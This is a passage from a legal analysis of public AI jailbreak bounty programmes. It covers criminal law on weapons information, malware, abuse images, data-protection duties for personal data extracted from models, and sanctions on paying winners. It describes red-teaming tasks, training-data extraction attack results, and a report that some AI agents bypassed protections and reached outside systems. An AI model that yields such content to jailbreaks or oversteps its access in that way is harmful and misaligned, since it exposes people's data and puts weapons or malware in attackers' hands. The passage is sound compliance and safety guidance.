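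Prosecutions under subsection (p) appear to be rare. TRAC, which compiles US court records, counts 12 convictions in fiscal year 2026 under all of section 842, which mostly deals with the explosives trade. In one subsection (p) case, a soldier, Jarrett Smith, pleaded guilty in 2020 after sending bomb-making instructions to an undercover agent who had talked about an attack. A sponsor who asks for evidence that a safeguard failed is in a very different position from Smith's.

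Section 175, the biological weapons statute, applies mainly to physical things. Anyone who knowingly develops, produces, acquires or possesses a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon faces up to life in prison. A lesser offence, with a maximum of ten years, covers possessing any of these items in a type or quantity that lacks a reasonable justification. The Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* describes the lesser offence as broader because it does not require proof that anyone meant to make a weapon.

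The statute exempts "prophylactic, protective, bona fide research, or other peaceful" purposes, according to the official text in GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. The US Congress' *Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989*, which created the offence, also states that it is not intended to restrict peaceful scientific research. These provisions help a laboratory holding a pathogen more than they help a bounty programme, because a transcript is not a biological agent and its holder doesn't need the exception. That would change if a sponsor offered extra money for proof that a recipe worked. A participant who followed the recipe at home would possess the agent itself, and a username on a contest site would be poor evidence of bona fide research.

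Text can still lead to liability under these statutes when it helps someone else. Section 175 also covers anyone who knowingly helps a foreign state or an organisation obtain a biological weapon. Section 229, the equivalent for chemical weapons, prohibits assisting or inducing "any person" to commit the main offence. It also exempts peaceful purposes, including research and protection against chemical weapons.

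The two main material-support statutes punish help for terrorism. Section 2339A applies when the defendant knows or intends that the help will go towards one of a list of crimes, which includes the biological and chemical weapons offences. Section 2339B covers help for a foreign group that the US government has designated as terrorist. The defendant must know about the designation or the group's terrorism, but does not need to support its aims. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which involved people who wanted to train designated groups to resolve disputes peacefully.

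Support under both statutes includes money, training in a specific skill and expert advice. A $5,000 prize could count as support, as could coaching a participant through a difficult weapons question. A sponsor that doesn't know it is paying a group's member lacks the knowledge these two offences require, but only until an investigator or another participant tells it who the winner is. Sanctions law can penalise the payment even without that knowledge.

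A sponsor has good reason to leave nuclear weapons information out of an open contest. The Atomic Energy Act treats data on the design of nuclear weapons as restricted wherever it originates, unless the government has declassified it. Passing on such data is a crime if the person intends to harm the United States or benefit a foreign country, or has reason to believe the data will have that effect. "Reason to believe" is easier to prove than knowledge, and foreign benefit is easier to foresee in a contest with entrants from 30 countries.

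### The free-speech argument

American sponsors and participants can argue that instructions are speech, that accurate information has lawful uses, and that the First Amendment generally protects both. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court protected even advocacy of violence, unless the speaker aims to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A researcher who submits a model's answer about nerve agents isn't urging anyone to act.

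Courts distinguish between advocacy and speech that helps someone commit a crime. Since *Giboney v. Empire Storage* (1949), the Supreme Court has refused to protect speech that is integral to a crime. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed murder victims' relatives to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. Few publishers would concede that, so the ruling may apply to few other cases.

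The legal scholar Eugene Volokh argued in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005) that the Constitution should protect most information that could help criminals, because so much of it also helps everyone else. He made exceptions for information given to a few people the speaker knows are likely criminals, information with almost no lawful use, and information that could cause extraordinary harm, such as a plague. On this view, the Constitution would protect much of what a weapons bounty produces, but it might not protect a complete and accurate recipe for a pandemic agent.

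The government has also tried to stop publication in advance. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin barred *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court ruled on whether the ban was lawful.

It is also unclear whether a model's output counts as speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it does, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies. But the sponsor's task description and the participant's report are human speech. The free-speech argument is therefore a good defence for people who discuss or report dangerous information without a criminal purpose, though the main US statutes mostly don't cover them anyway. It is little help to someone who knows that the recipient plans an attack. US free-speech law also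 doesn't bind courts in other countries. British and German courts protect expression too, but they let lawmakers restrict it more than US courts do.

### Possession in the United Kingdom

Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 is much stricter than US law. It is an offence to collect or record information likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism, or to possess a document containing such information. In 2019 Parliament extended the offence to viewing such a document online and raised the maximum sentence from 10 to 15 years. The prosecution does not have to show that the person sympathised with terrorism, let alone planned any.

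In *R v G* (2009), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that defendants must still know that they have the document and what kind of information it contains. The information must also be of a kind that calls for an explanation, so a railway timetable doesn't count. Bounty participants could rarely deny this knowledge, because they will have spent hours trying to get that information.

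The participant would have to rely on the defence of reasonable excuse. The statute gives journalism and academic research as examples, but other excuses can also qualify. Once a defendant offers enough evidence of an excuse, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. But courts judge reasonableness by an objective standard. One defendant in *R v G* claimed he had collected terrorist material to provoke prison staff, and the Lords held that this could not be a reasonable excuse even if it was true.

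Taking part in a properly run safety bounty looks like a much better excuse, although it isn't obviously academic research. Its strength would depend partly on whether the participant followed the rules and deleted the answer afterwards. Someone who still had the transcript a year after the contest closed would need a new reason for keeping it. A pseudonymous participant would also have to prove that the username in the contest records was theirs. In England and Wales, the Director of Public Prosecutions must consent to a charge, which makes a prosecution for honest testing unlikely but does not rule it out.

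Section 54 of the same Act makes it an offence to give or receive instruction in making explosives or chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or to invite someone to receive it. A court might regard a bounty for weapons information as such an invitation. A person has a defence if they acted wholly for a purpose other than assisting terrorism. A sponsor could probably show this about its own conduct, but it could not show it for participants it has never met.

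Under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, prosecutors can now charge a company with any UK offence that a senior manager commits within their authority, according to Forbes Solicitors' *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). If a sponsor has a British company, a head of safety who approves an unlawful task could make the company criminally liable too.

### Writing malware, running it and handing it over

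In the United States, the main offence is using malicious code. Section 1030(a)(5)(A) of Title 18 covers anyone who knowingly transmits a program, code or command and thereby intentionally causes damage, without authorisation, to a protected computer. In practice, almost any computer connected to the internet is protected. A participant who gets a model to write a destructive program does not commit an offence under this provision by doing so, because they have not sent the program to a victim or caused any damage.

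Spyware is an exception that sponsors could easily miss. Section 2512 prohibits making, possessing or selling a device if the person knows or has reason to know that it is mainly useful for secretly intercepting communications. The Justice Department has applied it to software, including a phone-monitoring app whose seller pleaded guilty in 2014. A sponsor that wants to test whether its model will write surveillance tools should get legal advice before asking strangers to produce them.

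British and German law can apply before anyone runs the code. Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers making, supplying or obtaining an "article", which includes a program, for use in a computer crime. Section 202c of the German Criminal Code covers producing, obtaining or passing on a program whose purpose is to commit certain computer crimes, if done to prepare for such a crime. Both offences carry up to two years in prison.

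| What the person does | United States | United Kingdom | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets a model to write the code | No general federal offence, but spyware is an exception | Offence if they intend someone to use it for a computer crime | Offence if committing a computer crime is the program's purpose and they are preparing one |
| Runs it on a machine whose owner has agreed | Generally lawful | Generally lawful | Generally lawful |
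| Runs it on someone else's machine without permission | Offence if they intentionally cause damage | Offence if they intend to impair the machine or are reckless about it | Offence if they intentionally delete or alter data |
| Hands it to another person | Offence if they knowingly help with or join in a crime | Offence if they intend criminal use or believe it likely | Offence on the same terms as writing it |

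The British rule on supplying code is the most awkward for an open contest, because a person who supplies code commits an offence if they believe someone is likely to misuse it. Under guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service, which handles most prosecutions in England and Wales, prosecutors should consider what thought the supplier gave to who would use the tool. The guidance contrasts circulating a tool to a closed, vetted list of security professionals with posting it openly. In a contest, sending malware only to the sponsor is close to the first situation, and posting it in the public chat is close to the second. The contrast also suggests that a sponsor takes more legal risk if its unprotected model writes working malware for 400 strangers than if it does so for 20 known testers.

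Germany's Federal Constitutional Court narrowed section 202c in 2009, after several people who worked with security tools challenged it. The court held that a program that could be used for crime falls under the section only if its developer built or altered it for that purpose and the purpose shows outwardly, for instance in the program's design or marketing. Testers who obtain malicious programs for authorised security checks aren't preparing a crime. The ruling helps honest participants, but it also means a sponsor's description of the software it wants could become evidence of the program's purpose.

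A security researcher with a good reputation can still be prosecuted for supplying malware in the past. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher who stopped the spread of the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2019 to two charges over malware he had helped write and sell years before. The judge sentenced him to time served. The charges concerned code for sale to criminals, so the case is no precedent against people who write malware for a test, but it does suggest that prosecutors pay attention to who receives the code.

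US prosecutors also have a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) uses the policy's definition of such research for AI testing, but the policy concerns computer access and does not change the weapons statutes.

### Why no bounty can request child sexual abuse material

Sexual images of children are the clearest case in which a good purpose does not make a request lawful. US federal law prohibits producing, distributing and possessing them. The ban includes computer-generated images indistinguishable from photographs of a real child, and altered images of an identifiable child. The law provides a narrow defence for a person who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. This may help someone who comes across an image by accident, but not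 someone who produced it to try to win $5,000.

In August 2026, in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026), a US federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of one charge against Anderegg, for possessing obscene images. Prosecutors accuse him of making abuse images with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and sending some to a minor. Older Supreme Court decisions protect the private possession of obscene material at home, and the government conceded that these images depicted no real child. Judge Lee expressed concern about applying those decisions to modern image generators but considered the court bound by them.

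The ruling does not help a sponsor, because the charges of producing, distributing and transferring the images remained, and a bounty requires participants to do at least the first two. A company's servers are also not a home. Another appeals court, in a decision reproduced in a filing at the US Supreme Court (2026), upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime images of children. It held that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images, whether the children in them are real or fictional.

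UK law recognises a narrow "legitimate reason" defence for possessing such an image but has no equivalent general defence for making one, and courts count creating a digital image as making it. The UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms that creating, possessing or distributing abuse images is illegal even when AI generated them. In Germany, *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) warns that purely artistic imagery and hosting a model abroad do not guarantee protection.

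Sponsors therefore need an explicit exclusion, including for accidental results. A participant whose model produces such an image should stop and report it without attaching a copy, because submitting it could be a further offence. US online providers that learn of apparent abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and the investigation of Anderegg began with such a report from Meta. Research on the subject can continue without the images. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), for example, examines open legal and technical questions and was written without generating, accessing or handling any illegal material.

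### Britain's scheme for authorised testers

These bans make it hard for developers to check whether their safeguards work. In November 2025 the UK government announced that it would let technology firms and child-safety charities test models for abuse material before release (BBC, *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*). Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that companies wanting to run such tests were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk". He said the scheme would also cover extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent and advice on grooming children.

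The scheme became law as sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 111 lets the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, create defences for people whom the minister has authorised to test whether someone built or adapted technology to create prohibited material, or whether the technology can create it. The minister may attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees and withdraw it.

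Both sections came into force on 29 June 2026, but they only give the minister a power to create the defence through regulations. Parliament must first approve a draft of these, according to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*. The minister must then authorise each tester. No regulations appear to have been made, so a developer cannot yet rely on the defence.

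Even with regulations in place, the scheme would suit a bounty badly. The UK Government memorandum refers to a "narrow group" of authorised testers and says that breaking safety conditions may need to be a crime punishable by a fine. In the Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), a minister promised rigorous oversight and strict, mandatory safeguards. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) adds that a group will work to prevent leaks and support testers who may find the work distressing. A sponsor could not provide any of this for people it knows only by username. The defence also cannot cover terrorism or computer misuse offences, so it would not protect authorised testers who run weapons or malware tests.

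Section 72 of the Act could also affect jailbreaks directly. It creates an offence, for England and Wales, of making, possessing or supplying a thing "made or adapted" for creating child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. It was not yet in force in August 2026. The UK Government says the offence targets offenders who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. But a "thing" includes "information in electronic form", which could arguably cover a jailbreak written to get abuse images out of a model. If a court agreed, a participant could commit the offence without producing any images, and the sponsor could commit it by storing the submission.

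Similar protection has been proposed in the United States. Stanford research described in Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* recommends that Congress let companies test their models for abuse material without fear of prosecution. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks US states for a safe harbor for good-faith prevention work. Both proposals concern organisations trying to make models safer, and a public contest would be hard to fit into either.

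### Rewording two tasks of the example programme

Suppose the sponsor first drafts its malware task this way: "Get the model to write ransomware that gets past current antivirus products. Prove that it works. The most destructive sample wins." The draft does not specify where participants may run the code, so some may try it on computers they do not own, which is a crime in all three countries. It rewards destructiveness, which does not help the sponsor learn why the safeguard failed, and it describes the program's purpose in terms that a German prosecutor could quote.

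A safer version might read: "Get the model to write a program that locks the marked files on our test machine. Do not run it anywhere else or share it. Send us the message identifier, and we will check the code." The sponsor owns the test machine and has agreed to the damage. Participants send only the identifier, so they don't need to pass the code to anyone. The request is still a realistic test of the model's safeguards, which should block a program that locks files. Some risk remains because participants could adapt the code for other targets.

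A poor draft of a request for weapons information would be: "Get complete instructions for a chemical weapon that could kill people in a crowded station, including where to buy the ingredients. The most practical answer wins." Writing this doesn't give an honest sponsor a violent purpose, but if a participant later carried out an attack, the sponsor would have to explain the request to investigators, and the reference to a target would make that harder. Asking where to buy the ingredients adds the kind of detail that the Congressional Research Service thought a court might find covered by section 842(p). The most practical answer is also the one most likely to be useful to a terrorist, which matters under section 58 in Britain.

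The sponsor could instead write: "Show that the model will answer any of our five listed questions, which it should refuse. A partial answer is enough. Do not save, test or share it." Specialists would choose questions whose answers are not themselves hazardous, as Anthropic did in its first invited programme. The task then mentions no victim and gives participants no reason to seek a usable recipe. If the platform also withholds the answers, participants might never view or possess the information, which is the best protection for those in Britain.

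Adding "for research purposes only" to the original drafts would achieve much less. A court would look at what the sponsor requested, what it rewarded and what it did with the results, so the label would count for little if the prize still went to the most practical weapon. A participant who enters to plan an attack remains liable for that whatever the wording, and the sponsor's legal position depends on what it knew when it gave them access and what it did after learning more.

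The reworded weapons task could also still be illegal for some participants, because countries have different laws on what their residents may possess. The sponsor could limit that task to participants in countries whose laws it has checked, and open the malware task more widely. Without identity checks, however, it would have to rely on participants to report truthfully where they live.

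## Personal data drawn out of a model

The example programme also asks participants to make the model reveal personal data. Criminal law does little to limit this task, since knowing a stranger's phone number is usually lawful, but data-protection law limits it much more. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable living person, whether or not anyone means harm. The United Kingdom has its own version with mostly the same rules. Both also protect participants' details, such as a winner's passport, but this task mainly puts people outside the programme at risk.

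### Where the details come from

A model that outputs a person's details may have memorised them from its training text. It may also have read them from a connected source, such as a customer's mailbox, or from another user's session if the company failed to keep sessions apart. Or it may have made them up, since a model that has seen millions of phone numbers can easily write one that looks right but belongs to nobody, or to the wrong person.

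Bounty programmes already pay for real leaks. 0DIN lists rewards of $5,000 for extracting training data or connected documents, and $15,000 for accessing another customer's data. OpenAI's bounty for agent hijacking also covers leaks of the user's sensitive information.

Memorised, leaked and invented personal details look the same in a transcript. Suppose a participant submits an answer that gives a named woman's address in Leeds. The developer can search its training data and logs for the address, but a platform testing another company's model has access to neither. Its judge would have to look the woman up in a directory or on social media. Under the GDPR, consulting, comparing and recording personal data all count as processing, so the check needs its own legal justification. It can also leave her worse off, because the judge's notes would then contain a confirmed address. The GDPR may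 still apply if the address is wrong, since inaccurate details about a real person are also personal data.

### How much real data models reveal

In the best-known result, from 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages of its training text, some of which contained people's contact details. OpenAI has long since replaced the model they attacked.

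Newer studies separate real details from invented ones more carefully. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) tested seven small open models whose training text included emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. They listed 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers from those emails, collected 315,000 outputs, and counted a detail as leaked only if it was on the list. The outputs contained 1,843 of the addresses and 1,091 of the phone numbers.

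Most of the plausible details matched nothing on the list. With one set of prompts, the model GPT-Neo-1.3B wrote an average of 1,632 different email addresses per 5,000 outputs, of which 27 matched. Some of the others may have been real addresses from elsewhere in the training data, but a sponsor that paid for every plausible address would probably pay mostly for invented ones.

Larger models leaked more email addresses. Of two models that differed only in size, the smaller revealed about 6 real addresses per run and the other, roughly nine times larger, revealed 263. The models were also more likely to reveal addresses that were repeated in the training text. They revealed 27% of those that appeared at least 50 times, but only 3 of the 1,806 that appeared once. Someone whose address is in a much-quoted email signature is therefore at far greater risk than someone whose address appears only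 once.

*Private Memorization Editing* (2025) reports that attackers succeed more often when they already have some of the training text. Given such text, the model GPT-J produced the correct email address 16% of the time, and about 4% of the phone numbers it wrote were correct. Few real attackers have that text, but they may not need it to get email addresses. Without it, Makhlouf and colleagues got almost as many email addresses from GPT-J, but fewer than half as many phone numbers.

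Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, doubt that memorization explains most reported leaks. They repeated such tests in 32 languages, and the tests extracted personal data much less often when they removed clues to the answer from the prompt. A model that knows a person's name and employer can often guess their work email address from the company's usual format. The guess exposes the person just as much, but deleting the address from the training data won't stop the model from guessing it.

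None of these figures gives a rate for a current commercial model. GPT-J and the others are small research models with no safety training. Commercial models are much larger, so they probably memorise more, but their developers train them to refuse requests for private details.

### Whether a model itself contains personal data

If a model contains personal data, the developer has duties towards the people concerned even before anyone extracts it. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Regulators must decide case by case, considering every method that someone is reasonably likely to use to extract the data. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining the personal data it was trained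 on, directly or through queries, is insignificant.

The opinion gives developers a reason to run extraction tests, because regulators may consider structured attacks on a model, and records of who ran them, when and how, as evidence of whether it is anonymous. A contest can supply some of that evidence, although usernames are a poor record of who did the testing. A contest that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the model is anonymous, while a successful extraction may undermine the developer's claim that it is.

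The criteria may soon change. The EDPB based its opinion partly on 2014 guidance and consulted until 30 October on a new draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026).

Regulators are also examining AI agents, which can reach private files without having memorised anything. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about recent tests and deployments of agents. Some agents had reportedly bypassed protections and reached outside systems. *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) says that Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead EU authority for several global technology companies, is discussing agents and model training with them. A sponsor that invites strangers to attack an agent with access to real customers' files should therefore expect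 questions from regulators.

### Who is responsible under European law

The GDPR can apply to a sponsor in the United States. It covers processing connected with a company's EU office, and it can cover foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. A sponsor that sells its model in the EU should assume that the GDPR applies, even if it could argue that the people whose data was exposed were never its customers.

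Most duties fall on the controller, who decides why and how to use personal data. A processor only handles data on a controller's behalf. The sponsor of the example programme is almost certainly a controller, because it decided to seek personal data and put up the prize. Refusing to look at the submissions would not change that. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held the Jehovah's Witnesses community jointly responsible for notes that its members took on people they visited. The community had organised and encouraged the visits, and the court did not require proof that the community had access to the notes.

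Participants may also be controllers, since they choose their own targets and methods. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities. An earlier law had the same exemption, and in the same case the court refused to apply it to the members' notes. Someone extracting addresses to win $5,000 has an even weaker claim to the exemption.

A platform that stores submissions on the sponsor's instructions is a processor. If it also uses them for its own purposes, it is a controller for that use. This seems likely to be common, since Gray Swan takes a broad licence to use submissions and 0DIN reuses them in its products. The model's developer may share responsibility. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the ICO favours joint responsibility where companies that deploy a closed model have little control over how it handles personal data.

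The EDPB wants the parties to settle these roles before processing begins. Its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) take the same case-by-case approach to companies that hire others to collect training data. A sponsor paying strangers to collect data from a model is in a similar position, although the draft does not cover bounties.

### Legal basis, notice and impact assessment

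A sponsor acting as controller needs a legal basis for processing. It can't get consent when nobody knows whose details will appear, so it would normally rely on legitimate interest. Under the EDPB's opinion, the interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The processing must be necessary, with no less intrusive way to achieve the same purpose, and the interests of the people affected must not outweigh the sponsor's.

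Testing a model's defences probably counts as a legitimate interest, since the EDPB gives improving threat detection as an example. Necessity is much harder to show, because the sponsor doesn't need real people's details if invented records would reveal the same weakness. The balance of interests is also unfavourable to the sponsor, because few people would expect a company to offer strangers money to extract their home address from a model.

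Data about health, religion, sexuality and some other matters needs a further exception, and none fits well. Jameson's *Mind the gap*, an analysis for a privacy professionals' association, lists four conditions under which the EDPB's scraping draft would tolerate such data. The activity must resemble a search engine's, the collection must be unintentional, it must be hard to foresee, and the controller must prevent the data from spreading. A bounty for medical details fails because the collection is deliberate. A sponsor that asks for phone numbers and unexpectedly receives a diagnosis has a better argument, though a bounty still doesn't much resemble a search engine.

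The controller must also tell people that it holds their data, normally within a month if it didn't get the data from them. The ICO has warned that people who don't know about "invisible processing" cannot exercise their rights. But a sponsor may have to investigate someone further before it can contact them. The GDPR doesn't require a controller to gather more data just to identify a person, and it doesn't require individual notice where that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The EDPB reads that second exception narrowly. Writing to a dozen people whose confirmed addresses the sponsor already has would not be a disproportionate effort.

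A controller must write an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. The personal-data task very likely requires one, since it encourages strangers to extract private details about people who can't object because they don't know about it. If the assessment finds a high risk that the sponsor cannot reduce, the sponsor must consult the regulator before opening the contest.

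### Copies the sponsor cannot delete

A controller may keep personal data only as long as it needs the data. A sponsor can usually repair a flaw using the prompt and a redacted answer, so it has little reason to keep a real address once it has confirmed the leak. It can delete the address from its servers and require the platform to do the same, but participants may still have copies.

Making every participant a processor would be hard to do lawfully, because the sponsor must choose processors that offer sufficient guarantees and can't assess those of someone it knows only by username. It would also need a binding contract requiring each participant to follow documented instructions, keep the data confidential, accept audits and delete the data at the end. Clicking "I agree" may create a contract even under a pseudonym, but the sponsor wouldn't know whom to sue and couldn't verify any claim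 of deletion. Delaying payment until winners confirm deletion would give the sponsor some leverage over those 12 people, but not over the other 388 participants.

Transfers abroad cause a similar problem. Sending personal data from the EU to a country without equivalent protection requires a safeguard, often standard clauses that the sender and recipient both sign. Participants from 30 countries may see the model's answers, and the sponsor cannot sign clauses with people it can't identify. UK law has a similar requirement.

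### When a submission reveals a data breach

Under the GDPR, a personal data breach is a security failure that leads to personal data being lost, altered, or disclosed or accessed without authorisation. The controller must notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless harm to people is unlikely, and must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring controllers to notify the regulator only of high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours.

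Whether a bounty submission triggers these duties depends mainly on where the data came from.

| Source of the details | EU and UK | US states |
|---|---|---|
| Another user's session or files | Normally a breach | A breach if the details include a listed type, such as a Social Security number |
| Memorised training text | Unsettled | Usually not a breach if the text was public |
| Invention | Not a breach, though false details about a real person are still personal data | Not a breach |

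The law on memorised text is unsettled because people can reasonably disagree about whether extracting it counts as a security failure. A regulator could argue that a jailbreak defeated a protective measure and disclosed the data. The developer could answer that anyone could already read the text online. The developer's permission for the test may also matter, depending on the programme's terms.

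European regulators consider a controller aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that one has occurred. That allows a short time to check a submission, but regulators are unlikely to excuse a sponsor that leaves reports unread. A platform acting as processor must notify the controller of a breach without undue delay.

American law is narrower. All 50 states require companies to report breaches, but generally only of listed types of data, such as a name together with a Social Security number or bank login. A home address alone rarely counts. California makes an exception for an employee or agent who acquires data in good faith for the company's purposes and doesn't misuse it. A vetted tester under contract might count as an agent, but a stranger known only by a username is less likely to. Since January 2026, California has normally required companies to notify affected residents within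 30 days of discovering a breach.

Many states also have general privacy laws, but these typically exempt publicly available information, so they would not cover much of what a model memorises from the web. California's law has stated since 2025 that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it, a position close to the EDPB's.

Paying someone who has obtained data does not remove the duty to report a breach. In 2016 Uber paid $100,000 through its bug bounty to two hackers who had taken data on 57 million people. The company had them sign confidentiality agreements before it knew their real names, and told the public only a year later. Uber then paid $148 million to settle with the states, and a jury convicted its former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal inquiry and concealing a crime.

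### Keeping real people out of the test

A sponsor can avoid most of these duties by planting fictitious records and paying only for those. It invents people, gives each a unique detail, and places the records where the model might reveal them. A judge can then check a submission against the sponsor's list without looking anyone up. The EDPB's scraping draft also recommends considering synthetic data in place of personal data, which makes planted records easier to defend to a regulator.

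Like other stand-in tasks, planted records work best for testing agents, in this case agents with connected files. Testing what a model has memorized is harder because the sponsor must add the records before training, or further train a copy of the finished model on text that contains them. The sponsor should repeat some records many times and include others only once, because repetition strongly affected leakage in the Enron test. The result is still an estimate of how the model handles real people's details.

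The invented details must not belong to a real person. North American phone numbers from 555-0100 to 555-0199 are safe because they are reserved for fiction, but a model may treat such familiar numbers differently from real ones. A long random customer code avoids both problems.

A sponsor that needs to test what a model reveals about real people can use volunteers who agree to be targets. Volunteers should know that strangers may keep any information they find, and that withdrawing consent later will not erase those copies. A home address also exposes everyone else who lives there, so volunteers should offer details that concern only themselves. The sponsor's employees make poor volunteers, because regulators doubt that people can freely refuse their employer.

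Fewer people see a real leak if participants redact personal data before submitting it. A participant can mask most of a phone number and include the message identifier. A platform testing someone else's model can't look up that identifier and may have to rely on the developer to check.

Even a well-designed test may produce a real person's details, so participants need a rule on when to stop. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, gives federal agencies a model policy for people who report software flaws. Under that policy, anyone who comes across sensitive data must stop testing, notify the agency immediately and not disclose the data to anyone else. 0DIN's terms encourage participants to use test accounts and keep findings confidential while 0DIN checks them, but they don't tell participants to stop, redact or delete when another person's data appears.

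For the example programme, the sponsor could invent records for 200 customers and put half of them in a simulated mailbox connected to the model. It could fine-tune a separate copy of the model on the rest, showing it some records once and others 50 times. The $5,000 prizes would go only to participants who obtained planted customer codes. Anyone who received what looked like a real person's details would have to stop and send the message identifier through a private form, without searching for that person. Staff would first check whether the details came from another user's session, since such a leak is the most likely to require notification within 72 hours.

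The sponsor also has to decide whether to pay for reports of personal data that participants find by accident. If it pays nothing, participants may not report what they find, but a large reward would encourage them to look for more. A reasonable compromise would be a small fixed payment for the first report of each flaw, regardless of how many people it exposes or how private the details are. Any data participants kept would mostly be about fictitious customers.

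## Sanctions and export controls when the recipient is unknown

A sponsor also has to work out whom it may pay. Sanctions law restricts dealings with particular people, companies and territories. The criminal statutes on weapons and malware depend mostly on what a sponsor knew or intended, but the United States can fine a sponsor for breaking sanctions even if it didn't know they covered the recipient. Export controls limit who may see certain technical information, so they can apply even to participants who receive no payment.

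### Whom a US sponsor may not pay

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, administers US sanctions. These sanctions bind US citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, everyone in the United States, and companies organised under US law. A foreign platform can also violate them if it causes an American sponsor to make a forbidden payment.

The sponsor would first compare the winner's name with OFAC's main list of sanctioned people and organisations, the SDN List. The list held more than 9,000 names in 2021 and changes often. Americans may not deal with anyone on it, directly or indirectly, and must freeze, or "block", any property they hold that belongs to someone listed.

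If the winner wants the money sent to a company, the sponsor also has to know who owns the company. Under the 50 percent rule, a company is blocked if blocked persons own half or more of it, even if the company itself is not listed. OFAC adds their stakes together, so two blocked people with 25% each are enough (*Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons*, 2014). If blocked persons control a company but own less than half of it, the rule does not apply, but OFAC advises caution because it may list the company later.

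The winner's location also matters because the United States embargoes Cuba, Iran, North Korea and, within Ukraine, Crimea and the occupied parts of Donetsk and Luhansk. An embargo covers nearly everyone who lives in the territory, whether or not OFAC has listed them.

Sanctions on Iran depend more on residence than on citizenship. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2012), work has Iranian origin if someone does it in Iran, or if an Iranian who normally lives there does it while abroad. A Canadian living in Tehran therefore can't take part, while an Iranian who has settled in Toronto usually can, provided they are not working for the Iranian government or anyone in Iran. The Cuba rules are stricter and cover Cuban citizens abroad until they take up permanent residence elsewhere.

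Embargoes apply to services as well as money, and access to a model for testing is arguably a service. The sponsor of the example programme could therefore break the Iran rules as soon as a registrant in Tehran logs in, and checking only the winners would not prevent this. OFAC has licensed some internet services for people in Iran, mainly for personal communication, but those licences may not cover a contest on an unreleased model.

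### What one forbidden prize could cost

Civil liability for sanctions violations is generally strict, so OFAC can fine a sponsor that neither knew nor had reason to know whom it was paying. Criminal liability requires a wilful violation. The maximum criminal penalty is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to the regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile.

For most sanctions programmes, the maximum civil penalty is $377,700 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The older statute that governs Cuba sanctions has a lower maximum of $111,308. OFAC's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) set both figures. They still apply because a government shutdown prevented publication of the inflation data needed for the 2026 increase, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*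 (2026).

Twice a $5,000 prize is only $10,000, so the maximum penalty for one prize in the example programme would be $377,700, which is more than 75 times the prize and more than six times the whole $60,000 prize fund.

A sponsor that made an honest mistake would probably pay far less. OFAC's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* set a starting figure of $10,000 for a transaction worth between $1,000 and $10,000. The base penalty depends on whether OFAC considers the case egregious, which usually means wilful or reckless, and whether the sponsor reported itself.

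| Starting penalty for one $5,000 prize | Sponsor reported itself | Sponsor did not |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | $2,500 | $10,000 |
| Egregious case | $188,850 | $377,700 |

OFAC can then raise the figure or lower it, for instance to credit cooperation or a good compliance programme. It can also close a case with a private warning letter.

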